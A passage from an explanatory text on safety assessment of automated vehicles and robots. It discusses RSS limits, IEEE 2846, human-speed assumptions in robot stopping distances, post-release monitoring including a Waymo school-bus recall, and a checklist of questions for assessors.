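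A further objection is that RSS guarantees only that the car won't cause a crash through its own fault. If the driver ahead brakes harder than $b_{\max}$, the car can obey every rule and still hit the car ahead. The scheme's designers accept this because no car can avoid every crash that other people might cause. They argue that there would be no crashes if all road users followed the rules. But pedestrians who cross away from crosswalks break them, and a safety case has to cover those pedestrians too. RSS does require the car to take care where its view is limited, but how slowly it must pass a parked vehicle depends on how fast the designers assume a hidden child can run.

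IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022, lists the kinds of assumptions that safety models for automated driving should include, such as how hard the vehicle ahead may brake and how long another road user takes to respond. It doesn't fix the values, so they can vary between countries and types of road. But a developer can also comply with values that are too optimistic, so an assessor has to examine the values as well as which assumptions are included.

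Where a machine has to stop before a person reaches it, industrial robot standards use a fixed value for walking speed, commonly 1.6 metres per second. If a robot needs 0.4 seconds to detect someone and stop, the person can cover 0.64 metres in that time. The designer adds the distance the robot moves and allowances for sensor error. Someone running at 4 metres per second would cover 1.6 metres, almost a metre more than planned.

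The usual argument for assuming a standard approach speed is persuasive for a fenced workshop, because trained workers rarely run towards a robot and a common figure makes machines easy to check. It is much less so for a hospital corridor, where visitors are untrained and children run. A developer who moves a robot from a factory to a hospital should measure how people move there before keeping the factory figure.

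### Keeping the assumptions true after release

Even well-chosen assumptions can stop being true once the system is in use. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *What's Really Different with AI?*, argue that developers can reduce the risk from an open environment but never eliminate it, because they can't foresee every situation. They therefore want developers to document their assumptions about that environment, monitor them in the field and update them. If an assumption fails in a way that raises the risk, the developer has to reassess the system and release an update, and in severe cases keep the whole fleet off the road. Post, Woods and IJtsma (2025), in *An Updatable Process to Assess Human Interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, apply this to how people interact with automation. They warn that wrong assumptions about this interaction often lead to breakdowns, and they propose that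 assessors repeat their analysis throughout the system's life.

Developers also have to show that an update worked. In December 2025, Waymo announced a recall because its cars could pass stopped school buses with flashing red lights. It had told regulators that it finished installing the software fix in November. NHTSA later opened a query into 2,895 vehicles because most of the incidents had occurred after that, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. The defect involved a traffic rule, not a prediction about people, but a developer who corrects a human model also has to show that the correction worked. Google's and Uber's simulations showed that the new software handled the old crash, but only data from the road can show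 how people behave around cars that use it.

### Questions for an assessor

- **Which numbers in the argument depend on how people behave, and where did each come from?** A reaction time from a standard, a braking limit from recordings and a designer's guess deserve different amounts of trust.
- **What do operators, passengers and complaints reveal that the model leaves out?** At Uber, the operators already knew about jaywalkers.
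- **Does any simulated person follow the same model as the planner?** If so, those tests can't reveal an error in it.
- **How often do dangerous manoeuvres occur in simulation and in the car's own logs?** The developer should show how the crash rate changes if the simulated frequencies are too low by a factor of two or three.
- **How wrong can the human model be before the system fails, and how wrong is it?** The two figures have to use the same scale and cover the same manoeuvres, including near-collisions.
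- **Who is the reference driver, and how fast is that driver going when the comparison begins?** If the model starts when the danger becomes visible, the developer needs separate evidence that the car approached carefully.
- **Who is supposed to step in when the software fails?** The developer should have measured how quickly that person notices a problem after an uneventful hour, and whether he or she tends to make the same mistakes as the software.
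- **Which version of the software were people reacting to when the developer collected the data?** A new manoeuvre can make old responses irrelevant, as Google's move to the right-hand edge of the lane may have done.
- **What evidence would make the developer stop?** A useful answer names a measurement, a threshold and a person with the authority to take the cars off the road.
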